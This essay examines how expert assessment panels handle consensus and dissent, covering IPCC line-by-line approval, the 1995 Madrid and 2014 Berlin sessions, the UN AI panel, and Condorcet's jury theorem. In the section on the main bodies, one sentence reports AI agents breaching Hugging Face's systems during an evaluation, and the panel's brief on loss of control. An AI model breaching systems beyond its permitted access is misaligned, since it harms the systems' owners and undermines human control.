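# Consensus and dissent in expert assessment reports

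## Assessment reports, consensus and dissent

In an assessment report, a panel of experts judges what existing research shows, to inform people who must make decisions. Governments and international organisations have commissioned such reports since at least the 1950s, on radiation, the ozone layer, climate change, biodiversity and food safety, and in the last few years on artificial intelligence. Panel members usually have to agree on what they publish. When they can't, someone must decide whether to drop the disputed point, word it loosely enough that nobody objects, give a range, or report the disagreement. For about two decades, researchers have debated how these choices affect readers, mostly focusing on climate reports. The debate now extends to AI, where experts differ widely on the chance of a catastrophe.

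### What an assessment adds to the research

In its guide for authors, IPBES (2018), the intergovernmental platform that assesses research on biodiversity, describes an assessment as a review and synthesis of the available knowledge, with added analysis and expert judgement. A research paper, by contrast, presents new work, and its authors answer for their own result. Assessment authors do no new primary research, although IPBES allows them to re-analyse data and models to address a specific question.

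A literature review is closer to an assessment report, but an assessment adds a judgement of the evidence. A minister might learn from a review that eleven studies found an effect and four did not. The minister should also learn from an assessment whether the panel thinks the effect is real, and how confident its members are. Anyone can check a review's list of studies, but a judgement is the view of particular people, so it matters who holds it and whether the whole panel agrees.

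Policy advice goes beyond assessing evidence to recommend an action, which most international assessment bodies do not do. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace this separation of assessment from advice to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. The General Assembly created that committee in 1955 to evaluate the evidence on radiation and left other bodies to set safety standards.

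An assessment can be useful without settling a disagreement. In *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, a National Academies committee reviewed some thirty years of reports on global environmental change and listed what they had contributed. One contribution is an authoritative answer to a question on which policy has stalled, such as how much ozone loss it takes to affect skin cancer rates significantly, provided the available knowledge can support a clear answer. Where models and instruments conflict, the committee thought a panel should instead test rival claims against each other, "sharpen disagreements" and set out what research should tackle next. By that standard, a panel whose members disagree more at the end than at the start may still have done its work well, as long as readers can see where they disagree.

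### The main bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports from the published literature. The IPCC (2024) describes the reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The "Panel" is the IPCC's 195 member governments, not the scientists.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine appoint a committee of experts for each study. Their Consensus Study Reports typically include recommendations, according to the front matter of *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017). The Academies therefore draw the line between assessment and advice in a different place. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency founded in 2002, assesses risks in the food chain. According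 to EFSA's *About us*, its scientific panels write most of its advice, usually at the request of the European Commission, the European Parliament or a member state.

The International AI Safety Report, one of two assessments that deal with AI, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) synthesises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI but does not recommend specific policies. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on the text, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it.

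Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that published its first report in July 2026. A shorter brief in September covered AI agents that had breached the systems of the company Hugging Face during an evaluation by OpenAI. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts neither predicted a severe loss of human control nor treated their uncertainty as evidence that such systems would stay controllable.

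### Four things called consensus

People use the word "consensus" for at least four different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Field consensus is agreement among the researchers who work on a question, whether or not they have ever met. Velasco and colleagues give the example of genetically modified crops. During the political fights of the 1990s and 2000s, studies in toxicology, epidemiology and agricultural science converged on the conclusion that approved crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones. This agreement did not come from a meeting, and considerable public opposition continued.

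Panel consensus is agreement among the members of one panel on its text, and it comes in degrees. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claimed "broad consensus" among its members but said it expected no member to endorse every point.

In diplomacy, consensus can mean only that nobody objected. InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, defines a decision by consensus as one to which no party makes a formal, explicit objection. The presiding officer judges the sense of the meeting, asks for objections and, if there are none, declares the matter decided. Standards bodies use a looser definition. Under the entry *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, consensus requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned, but "need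 not imply unanimity". A lone objector can therefore block consensus in a treaty negotiation, but not necessarily in a standards body.

Before the IPCC publishes a Summary for Policymakers, the short version of a report that most officials read, delegates of its member governments go through it line by line and must accept each sentence. Velasco and colleagues credit this procedure with securing political support for the findings, but also warn that it may affect what the summary emphasises or softens. By contrast, the findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI need no UN review or approval, according to its *FAQ*.

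The early history of that AI panel shows that adopting a resolution by consensus does not guarantee later agreement. The General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus in August 2025, meaning that no delegation formally objected that day. Six months later, the assembly had to vote on the panel's membership. Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

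A hypothetical case shows how all four can differ. Six countries share a river with ten old dams of the same design, and they appoint twenty engineers to assess the dams. The draft report contains the sentence "Seepage is weakening the foundations." At the last session, the chair asks whether any member formally objects to the sentence, though a majority can adopt it even if someone does. The six governments then decide whether to accept the report.

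Suppose nearly every dam engineer in the world thinks the sentence is true, but the governments chose the panel by nationality, and eight of its twenty members happen to doubt it. The eight object and the governments reject the report, so the only consensus in this case is field consensus.

Or suppose the profession is split, but the governments picked all twenty panel members from one school of thought, and all twenty believe the sentence. One of them objects anyway because she thinks the foundations lie outside the panel's mandate, and again the governments refuse the report. The only agreement in this case is the panel's agreement on the science.

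In the next case, both the profession and the panel are split. After three days of argument, the eight doubters want to leave, so they stay silent when the chair asks for objections. The chair records a consensus, which the governments then reject. In the final case, the split is the same, but the doubters have the stamina to continue. They object formally, the majority overrules them, and all six governments accept the report because it will help them borrow money for repairs.

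A headline reporting "consensus on dam danger" would be true in some sense in every one of these cases, but the cases differ greatly in their value to a reader. Agreement across the field is evidence about the dams. Agreement among twenty people is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on who picked them. Silence at the last session and approval by governments are mostly evidence about the session and the governments, rather than about the dams.

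### Uncertainty and disagreement

A second confusion is between uncertainty and disagreement. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* defines uncertainty as limitations in the available knowledge that affect the probability of possible outcomes. A single engineer can be uncertain, whereas disagreement requires at least two people and can exist without uncertainty. If half a panel is sure that a dam will fail and the other half is sure that it will not, the panel's average probability of failure is 50% even though no member is uncertain.

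Real panels mix the two. Suppose the river countries appoint two panels and ask each for the chance that a particular dam will fail within fifty years. On the united panel, every member answers 10%. On the divided panel, half the members answer 1% and half answer 19%. Both panels average 10% and publish "about 10%", so readers can't tell from the published figure which panel was divided.

For some decisions, it makes no difference whether a panel agrees on a 10% chance of failure or is divided, with estimates that average 10%. Suppose a dam's failure would cost 100 million euros, and reinforcing the dam for 5 million would prevent it. At 10%, the expected loss from leaving the dam alone is 10 million, so reinforcement is worth the money. An official who finds the two halves of the divided panel equally credible, and who has to decide today, should reinforce the dam whichever panel wrote the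 report.

The loss appears once the official can wait and find out more. Suppose that a survey of the foundations would show which half of the divided panel is right. If the true figure is 1%, leaving the dam alone has an expected cost of 1 million, which beats spending 5 million. If it is 19%, the expected cost of leaving it is 19 million, and reinforcement wins. With even odds on the two outcomes, the expected cost after the survey is

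½ × 1 million + ½ × 5 million = 3 million euros,

against 5 million without it. The survey is therefore worth up to 2 million euros to the readers of the divided panel. To the readers of the united panel it is worth nothing, because that panel has no rival camps for the survey to decide between. (Other research might still reduce the uncertainty its members share.) An official who has seen only "about 10%" cannot tell which situation applies, and has no reason to ask what one half of the engineers knows or assumes that the other half does not. No member of the divided panel even believes the published number.

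When the same judgement applies to all ten dams, the average also hides the risk of several failures. Assume that the dams share the same unknown chance of failure and fail independently. Both panels then expect an average of one failure in fifty years. For the united panel, the chance of three or more failures is about 7%. For the divided panel, it is about 29% if the pessimists are right and close to zero if the optimists are, which averages to about 15%, roughly double the united panel's figure.

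### The tail and the likely range

Three failures where one was expected is a small case of tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. The name refers to the thin end of a probability curve. Panels seldom show the whole curve. More often they give a best estimate and a range, and the best-known convention for such ranges is the IPCC's. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so its authors judge a likely range to have at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. Up to a third of the probability may lie outside the range. If that third is split evenly between the two sides, the chance of a value above the top of the range is about one in six. The range does not show how far above the top the value might be.

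The best estimate of river flow is enough for a farmer planning irrigation for ordinary years. But a town council with a four-metre flood wall might read that the highest flood of the century will probably reach three metres, with a likely range of two to four. The wall would keep the town dry throughout that range, so the council cannot decide whether to raise it without information about floods above four metres. Outcomes outside the likely range also matter when harm grows much faster than its cause or cannot be undone.

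In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then became anchored in policymakers' minds. They accepted that consensus had mattered to governments earlier. But with the general credibility of climate science established, they thought it equally important for policymakers to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus "may exclude or downplay". Studies differ on whether panels actually omit or understate the extremes.

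The UN's AI panel now publicly faces the question of what to publish when its members disagree. The panel says it has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* complains that governments founded the panel without settling how it would get its rules of procedure, whereas the IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states to decide theirs. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, asks the panel to publish how it makes decisions when members disagree.

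The divided panel of dam engineers could report the average, the range from 1% to 19%, one camp's figure with a dissenting note from the other, or both figures with the reasoning behind each. An official who saw only the average would not know that the panel was split. Reporting both figures with their reasoning would show the disagreement, but an official who is not an engineer would then have to choose between them.

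## The rules by which panels approve a report

Whether a divided panel can publish both of its figures depends on its decision rule, particularly how many objectors it takes to block a sentence. At the IPCC, a single government can sometimes do so. On the panels that classify causes of cancer for the World Health Organization, a member who disagrees may be outvoted.

### From strict rules to loose ones

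The IPCC applies three rules to different parts of the same report. Appendix A to its governing principles (IPCC, 2013) reserves the word "approval" for the Summary for Policymakers, which needs "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement" among government delegates. "Adoption" is looser and applies to the longer text of a Synthesis Report, which combines the work of the three working groups (on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation). Delegates go through that text section by section, about a page at a time. "Acceptance" covers the chapters, which hold most of the science. Delegates accept a chapter without debating its wording, agreeing only that it gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view", and the cover of the volume must state that governments have not approved it in detail.

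At the US National Academies, governments have no role in approving reports. A study committee has to agree on its own text and then submit it to outside reviewers, who stay anonymous until publication. The committee must answer every comment but need not accept any of them. The Academies do not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and reviewers do not see the final version. Neither the reviewers nor the agency that paid for the study can remove a sentence, although the Academies' Report Review Committee can hold a report back until the study committee has dealt properly with the comments. A study committee member who still disagrees can write a dissent.

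The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has the loosest rule of the three. It convenes a working group of scientists to judge how strong the evidence is that a substance or exposure causes cancer. The Preamble to its monographs defines consensus as broad agreement but "not necessarily unanimity", and the chair may poll the members when agreement is not apparent. Under the 2006 version of the Preamble, a group whose members differed significantly in their scientific interpretations also had to summarise each interpretation, the reasons for it and how much support it had.

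A majority can decide the matter at IARC partly because the working group has to place the substance in one of a few categories and so cannot settle a dispute by leaving the point out. An IPCC summary does not have to give a verdict of this kind. Delegates who cannot agree on a sentence can drop it, and readers of the finished summary will not notice the omission.

### How an IPCC report reaches approval

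Governments have most power at the beginning and end of an IPCC report. In between, the authors control the text.

| Stage | Who does what | What an objection can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Governments agree on the scope, outline, schedule and budget | One government can delay the whole report or keep a topic out of the outline |
| Choice of authors | The elected bureau of each working group picks authors, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations supply | A government can leave a scientist off its list, but the bureau may look beyond the lists |
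| First draft | Authors write; outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment | Reviewers can stop nothing, but authors must take account of their comments |
| Second draft | Governments and experts comment for at least eight weeks | Governments have no more power here than other reviewers |
| Final draft | Authors revise the chapters; governments send written comments on the draft summary | Authors still decide the wording |
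| Working group session | Delegates approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | One government can hold up a sentence or figure in the summary; authors can resist wording that contradicts the chapters |
| Panel session | Governments accept the finished report | The Panel can note disagreements but cannot change an approved summary |

Reviewers of an IPCC report can influence the text but cannot veto it. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who are not among its authors and who help keep it balanced and complete. After the report is accepted, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

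Authors' one real power in the approval session is to refuse false or exaggerated sentences, because the summary has to be consistent with the chapters. Deletions are harder to resist, because a summary that leaves out a true finding does not contradict the chapters, and the procedures give authors no right to insist that the finding stay in. In effect, a sentence needs the agreement of both scientists and governments to get into the summary, and a single determined government may be able to keep it out.

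A finding dropped from the summary remains in the chapters, but far fewer people will see it there. In the Fifth Assessment Report, each full volume ran to about 2,000 pages, each technical summary to fewer than 100, and the Summary for Policymakers was about a third as long as the technical summary, according to Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*. Sentences from the summary, rather than the chapters, end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations, according to the book chapter *The Politics of Approval*.

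### The rule for failed consensus

Read literally, Principle 10 of the IPCC (2013) principles allows a sentence to stay in the summary despite one government's objection, next to a note recording the disagreement. The principle obliges governments to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they judge consensus impossible on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific differences go in the scientific document itself, while differences over policy or procedure go in the minutes of the session.

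Chapter authors have a parallel duty to identify competing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. According to slides by the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, which the scientists' network ENSSER (2025) put online, authors must also record scientifically valid views even when these cannot be reconciled with the consensus. They do not need any government's agreement to do so.

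For the summary, however, Principle 10 leaves the governments that disagree over a sentence to judge whether they can reach agreement, and it sets no deadline and no default text. In a paper that the secretariat of the IPCC (2026) compiled for a review of the rules, bureau member Şiir Kilkiş asks for contingency plans for approval sessions that end without consensus, and calls their absence "a void in the principles and procedures". Delegates who want to finish before their flights leave can delete the sentence more easily than they can record a disagreement.

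### Madrid, 1995

In November 1995, the IPCC's working group on climate science met in Madrid to approve the summary of its part of the Second Assessment Report. In the draft, the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on global climate. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, considered the evidence preliminary and wanted more emphasis on the uncertainties. Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter on detecting human influence, worked through the objections with a side group of scientists and delegates. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway recount in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that participants tried about 28 words before the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". The approved summary explains why scientists could not yet quantify the human influence well, but concludes that the balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence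 on global climate".

"Appreciable" implies that the influence is fairly large, while "discernible" implies only that scientists can detect it. The weaker word was arguably more accurate for a chapter about detection. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had the formal power to block consensus, but they got only a softer adjective, not the word "preliminary", and the main finding stood.

A louder dispute followed, over the chapter itself. After Madrid, Santer revised it to respond to comments from governments and other reviewers, and removed a concluding summary that the other chapters did not have. In June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, charged in the *Wall Street Journal* that more than 15 sections had changed after the scientists accepted the text, and that the changes removed expressions of doubt. Santer and some forty colleagues replied that the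 IPCC's procedures required authors to respond to the comments, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider examined the affair in 2001 and found no breach of the rules, though Schneider had attended the Madrid meeting.

The current procedures are stricter. Apart from grammar and minor editing, authors may change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. The list deals with the complaint about secrecy, but the procedures would not have satisfied everyone who sided with Seitz, because scientists still adjust a chapter to fit a text that governments have approved.

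### What changes between draft and approval

For years, people argued about approval sessions mainly from anecdotes. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that governments received with the final text for all eight summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports. Every summary got longer, by 17% to 53%. For the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation, the paper also classifies each of the 886 changes by purpose. Authors made 598 of these before the approval session, in response to written comments, and 288 came during the session.

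The changes made before the session differed in purpose from those made during it. Clarity and scientific rigour together accounted for 38% of the purposes that the researchers assigned to changes before the session, and 23% during it. Policy relevance rose from 6% to 15%, and making the text more comprehensive, for example by adding examples, rose from 8% to 15%. Changing how far the text qualified a statement accounted for about 5% of purposes before the session and 6% during it. One would expect a larger increase if delegates had mostly used the plenary to hedge the findings.

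This is weaker evidence against political interference than it looks. The researchers relied on their own familiarity with the summary they classified, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote it. None of their eleven categories covered changes made to protect a government's interests. A delegate who wants a sentence changed for diplomatic reasons will probably ask for more balance or clarity, and the change would then count under one of those headings.

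Still, the measurements of length show that contentious topics often gained text. One example is the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted so far, which implies a limit on future emissions. *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea moved through the IPCC, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions at the 2013 session on climate science. Critics also objected that a figure relating carbon dioxide to temperature focused only on one gas. The chapter authors had picked up warnings during the review and had prepared their text with such objections in mind. According to reports from the meeting, the carbon budget was the last part of the summary to win approval. By Mach and colleagues' count, the findings on cumulative emissions had grown from 145 words to 275.

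Total length can also hide deletions. For each summary, the team divided the words deleted by the words added. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six of the eight summaries, but 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts and 0.33 for the 2014 summary on mitigation. Published accounts describe both of those sessions as unusually tense. The team thought that tension may have led to the cuts, or that heavy rewriting by the authors beforehand may have made the sessions tense.

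### The 2014 mitigation summary

The mitigation summary grew by 27% between the draft that governments received and the final text, but delegates at the approval session in Berlin in April 2014 removed some of its most policy-relevant content. Mach and colleagues counted three lost figures and ten lost figure panels, which had shown greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or by income. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

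How to group countries was one of the hardest questions in the negotiations then under way towards the Paris Agreement. The 1992 climate convention had divided the world into developed and developing countries and given the developed ones heavier duties. Sorting countries by current income instead put fast-growing economies such as China in a middle group whose emissions had risen steeply. A chart that did this could be used to argue for giving those countries new obligations, even if a statistician might regard it as neutral. Several governments refused to have the chart in a document that all of them would have endorsed.

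Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter to the working group's co-chairs. He wrote that the small group negotiating his section could approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. Delegates removed nearly all the explanations and examples. Stavins did not accuse them of bad faith, since their job was to look after their countries' interests, but he thought the result should be called a "summary by policymakers". Other authors joined the debate that summer, as Pidcock (2014) reported in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* for Carbon Brief, a climate science and policy website.

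The cut figures remained available in the underlying report, because governments accept its chapters without editing them. However, readers of the summary could not tell that scientists had proposed including the figures or that some governments had objected. Principle 10 would have allowed a note about this.

The Synthesis Report of the same cycle, which governments approved in Copenhagen later that year, had a similar loss. Its summary grew by 35% but lost a 156-word box about Article 2 of the climate convention, which sets the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. A box on the same article had survived long discussion at the session on impacts a few months earlier, and had grown by a third. The topic alone does not explain the cut, and Mach and colleagues think that the mood of a session and the skill of its chairs matter a good deal. *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus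 in the Making* (2021), by the political scientist Kari De Pryck, follows the making of this summary. In De Pryck's account, scientists and delegates build the agreement in the final text together by finding wording to accommodate objections, so it is not a purely scientific agreement.

### The case for giving governments a veto

Some IPCC leaders used to deny that governments had changed anything in the summaries for political or ideological reasons, as John Houghton, who had chaired the Madrid session, did in 2007. That claim is hard to maintain after the Berlin session, and De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, quotes Houghton and notes that social scientists have increasingly challenged it.

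A better defence is that approval is political but the veto's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dispute the science later. De Pryck describes a general expectation that nobody will reopen approved statements in other international forums, especially the UN climate negotiations. Mach and colleagues call this joint ownership and say it gives the summaries more influence than the chapters have. The argument depends on the veto, because a government that had lost a vote on a sentence would not feel bound by it.

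Supporters also say that approval makes the text clearer, because delegates ask what a sentence means and authors have to explain it on the spot. The evidence is mixed. On a standard score based on the length of words and sentences, four of the eight summaries became easier to read between draft and approval and four became harder. Most did connect their ideas more explicitly after approval. The researchers found that nearly all the summaries used more abstract wording than comparable reports by the World Bank and the US government. They recommended professional editors as a remedy, and editors would not need a veto over the text.

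Even some critics of the Berlin session want governments to stay involved. Navroz Dubash and colleagues, who had worked on the mitigation report, argued that scientists should keep producing summaries with governments rather than try to insulate themselves from politics. Authors who anticipate how a chart will look to a negotiator may find a version that governments will accept. That seems sensible for charts, since there are usually several honest ways to group the data, but it helps less when a government objects to the finding itself.

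Governments need a say over what they endorse if they are to own it, but ownership doesn't explain why a finding that one of them rejects should disappear without any record. A country could own the rest of the summary and have its objection to one paragraph recorded, roughly as Principle 10 describes. Critics would probably reply that once one country has its exception, others will want theirs, and the summary will reach the negotiations full of reservations. The IPCC has so rarely used the rule this way that it is hard to know whether this would happen.

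### A summary that failed altogether

Governments met in Nairobi at the end of October 2025 to approve a summary of the seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN Environment Programme's broad assessment of climate, nature, land and pollution, but could not agree on one. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the assessment, told the BBC that the United States had stayed away until the end, then joined by teleconference to say it could not agree with most of the report. Its objections covered climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers also resisted the passages on fossil fuels. UNEP published the full report in December without a government-approved summary, although the previous edition, in 2019, had one.

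Unlike their counterparts in Berlin, these authors kept their findings but lost the governments' endorsement. Whether that is the worse outcome depends on what an assessment is for. A minister in a sympathetic government can still use the full report, but in a negotiation, delegates who dislike its conclusions can truthfully say that their governments never agreed to them.

### The IPCC in 2025 and 2026

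The first sessions to approve summaries from the IPCC's current cycle, its seventh, are due in 2027. The disputes of the past two years have been about the schedule. One group of countries wants all three working group reports out before the UN's second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Another group, whose most vocal members include India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wants one or more to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out the case for a slower schedule: the bureaux selected authors only in August 2025, and the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, which leaves less than three years for work that should proceed at a reasonable pace.

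A session in Lima ended without agreement on the AR7 timeline in late 2025. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reported that the delay had no precedent. A session in Bangkok in March 2026 also ended without agreement. The October session in Addis Ababa was the sixth failure in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and Skea suspended it with neither a schedule nor a budget. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a 2027 budget at a resumed online session on 4 December, but deferred the schedule again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea welcomed the "constructive tone". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue only under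 very difficult conditions.

Under a unanimity rule, a failure to decide can favour one side. Skea had warned that the reports could appear in time for the stocktake only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later publication have largely got it without the Panel agreeing to it.

The deadlock has also become a dispute about the decision rule. On procedural questions, Principle 10 refers the Panel to the World Meteorological Organization's regulations, which provide for voting. In the IPCC paper on the review of the rules, Vautard and the French government complain that no mechanism exists for deciding on schedules, and suggest leaving them to the working groups' bureaux. The Saudi representative calls consensus "a red line". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that Saudi Arabia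 asked in Bangkok for consensus on every decision, including procedural ones, and that India agreed. The Netherlands opposed extending the consensus requirement, and governments left the rules unchanged.

The paper includes a complaint from Malak Nory, a member of the bureau, that the rules set no minimum attendance for approving a report, so a small number of mostly developed countries could approve key passages while others are absent. Nory proposes requiring at least half the members to be present. Only 106 of the IPCC's 195 member countries sent representatives to Bangkok. A consensus there would have needed the assent of slightly more than half the membership, and the countries that could not afford to send anyone would have counted as agreeing.

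The governments in Bangkok disagreed about how the minutes should record disagreement. Germany, France and Belgium objected that the draft minutes of earlier sessions did not name the countries behind each position, which made it hard to tell what had happened. Saudi Arabia opposed stating how many speakers had supported or opposed a proposal. India argued that the numbers on each side do not matter in a body that works by consensus. Belgium answered that the request was to see who had said what, not to abandon consensus. The Panel deferred the minutes of all three sessions.

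## Whether a panel should have to agree

A unanimity rule lets one member's objection block a statement, so a government that dislikes a finding has a reason to want such a rule. People who have no finding to suppress also defend unanimity rules, usually on four premises: agreement among experts is a sign of truth; members who have to agree must answer one another's objections; governments need a single text they can act on; and interested parties will exploit any dissent a panel publishes. Each premise is partly right, though the first is much weaker than it looks.

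### Agreement as a sign of truth

The mathematics behind the first premise goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. It applies to a group whose members each answer a yes-or-no question, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. As such a group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches certainty.

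Take a panel of 11 independent members who are each right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*),

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 11. Adding up the cases from six to eleven gives a 92% chance that the majority is right. The chance that all 11 are right is 0.7^11, or about 2%.

| Vote | How often the panel splits this way | Chance that the larger side is right |
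|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 10–1 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 9–2 | 20% | 99.7% |
| 8–3 | 26% | 98.6% |
| 7–4 | 24% | 92.7% |
| 6–5 | 19% | 70% |

If 11 panel members judged a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, unanimity would be very strong evidence, since all 11 would be wrong together only about twice in a million times. But only about one panel in fifty would be unanimous. Unanimity is more likely on easy questions. If each member were right 99% of the time, all 11 would be right in about 90% of cases, but governments seldom convene panels for such questions. When panels regularly publish unanimous reports on hard questions, the agreement must have another cause. The members may have talked until they agreed, whoever appointed them may have picked people who already agreed, or the doubters may have given way.

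Even occasional deference to the chair makes unanimity much weaker evidence. Suppose that on one panel in ten, everyone adopts the chair's answer, which is right 70% of the time, while members of the other nine panels judge independently. About 85% of unanimous reports would then come from panels that followed their chairs, and a unanimous report would be right only about 75% of the time. An 8–3 vote could come only from an independent panel, so its majority would still be right 98.6% of the time. A reader who cannot see how the panels worked therefore has more reason to trust the 8–3 report than the unanimous one.

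The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, notes that it is hard to judge when the theorem's conditions hold in practice. But members who share evidence can become better informed even though their views are no longer independent, as when one engineer has inspected a dam's drains and shows the others her photographs. Members can also divide up a large body of evidence that no one could master alone.

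Pressure to agree is harder to excuse. In 1956, the US National Academy of Sciences published a consensus statement by leading geneticists on the biological effects of atomic radiation. According to research by John Beatty, which Miller recounts in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the statement concealed major disagreements about safe doses. The geneticists worried that if they looked divided, physicists would claim the subject for themselves. They also believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

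### Miller's conditions

Miller argues that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge best explains why people agree. Knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, and each is a matter of degree.

One of Miller's conditions, social calibration, is that the people who agree must mean the same thing by their terms and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence. The consensus document from the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo arguably failed this condition, because delegates could read terms such as "reproductive rights" in different ways. A panel that settles an argument by choosing a vaguer word risks the same failure.

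The next condition is apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. This condition is needed because people with little in common can still agree on a wrong answer, as happened with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive there, and drug companies had little interest in an illness that one course of antibiotics would cure. These separate influences all favoured the acid theory. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus. In 2005, he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for their work.

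Miller also requires social diversity, and defends it with a thought experiment. Scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and epidemiology and chemistry both seem to support them, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded all the studies. The evidence still looks varied, but the money may explain the agreement better than knowledge does. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can guard against this problem without social diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder for a group to constrain its members' judgements. The case for diversity seems stronger for a panel that governments appoint, because readers can check who the members are and who pays them more easily than they can check the panel's methods.

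A consensus does not have to be unanimous. Miller counts the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus even though a few scientists reject it. If 100 people each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is only about a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but about a 97% chance that more than 90 do. A field that knows something will usually still contain dissenters, and a panel that represents the field fairly may include one.

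### Answering objections

On an eleven-member panel that decides by majority vote, six members can ignore the objections of the other five. Under a unanimity rule, they have to persuade every objector or change the text. This is an advantage, but changing the text is often easier than persuading anyone, and an objector who is holding up ten tired colleagues may give in without having heard a good answer.

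The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that deliberating groups are prone to groupthink, in which members yield to their peers and keep quiet about contrary evidence. She would rather combine judgements that members have formed independently. Jürgen Habermas cites studies in which critical discussion brings people closer to the truth. Miller describes the overall evidence as mixed.

Solomon also doubts that science should aim for consensus. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical successes, such as correct predictions or working technology, and this is rare. Otherwise, some researchers should keep working on rival theories. Her main practical case is the panels that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened from 1977 to 2013 to write consensus statements on disputed medical questions. She argues that a statement was premature if the evidence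 was insufficient and unnecessary if it was already clear. She allows that a panel can help when the evidence is sufficient but not yet clear, but thinks that the NIH usually missed that interval.

Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such panels also answer questions that researchers do not ask in their ordinary work, because the questions arise only where science meets policy. This seems right for most assessment reports. A minister who has to decide about a dam this year needs the engineers' judgement even if a consensus among them would be premature. That is a reason to convene the panel, but it does not show that the panel should have to agree.

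John Beatty and Alfred Moore (2010) suggest a way to preserve objections without letting them block the report. As Miller summarises their argument, effective criticism requires people who really hold the dissenting view, and a group that includes them may never reach agreement. The group can instead aim to agree that its deliberation was adequate. Its conclusion can then stand as the group's position even though some members still think it is wrong. An engineer whose own estimate is 19% could accept "about 10%" as the panel's answer, provided that the others had seriously addressed her reasons.

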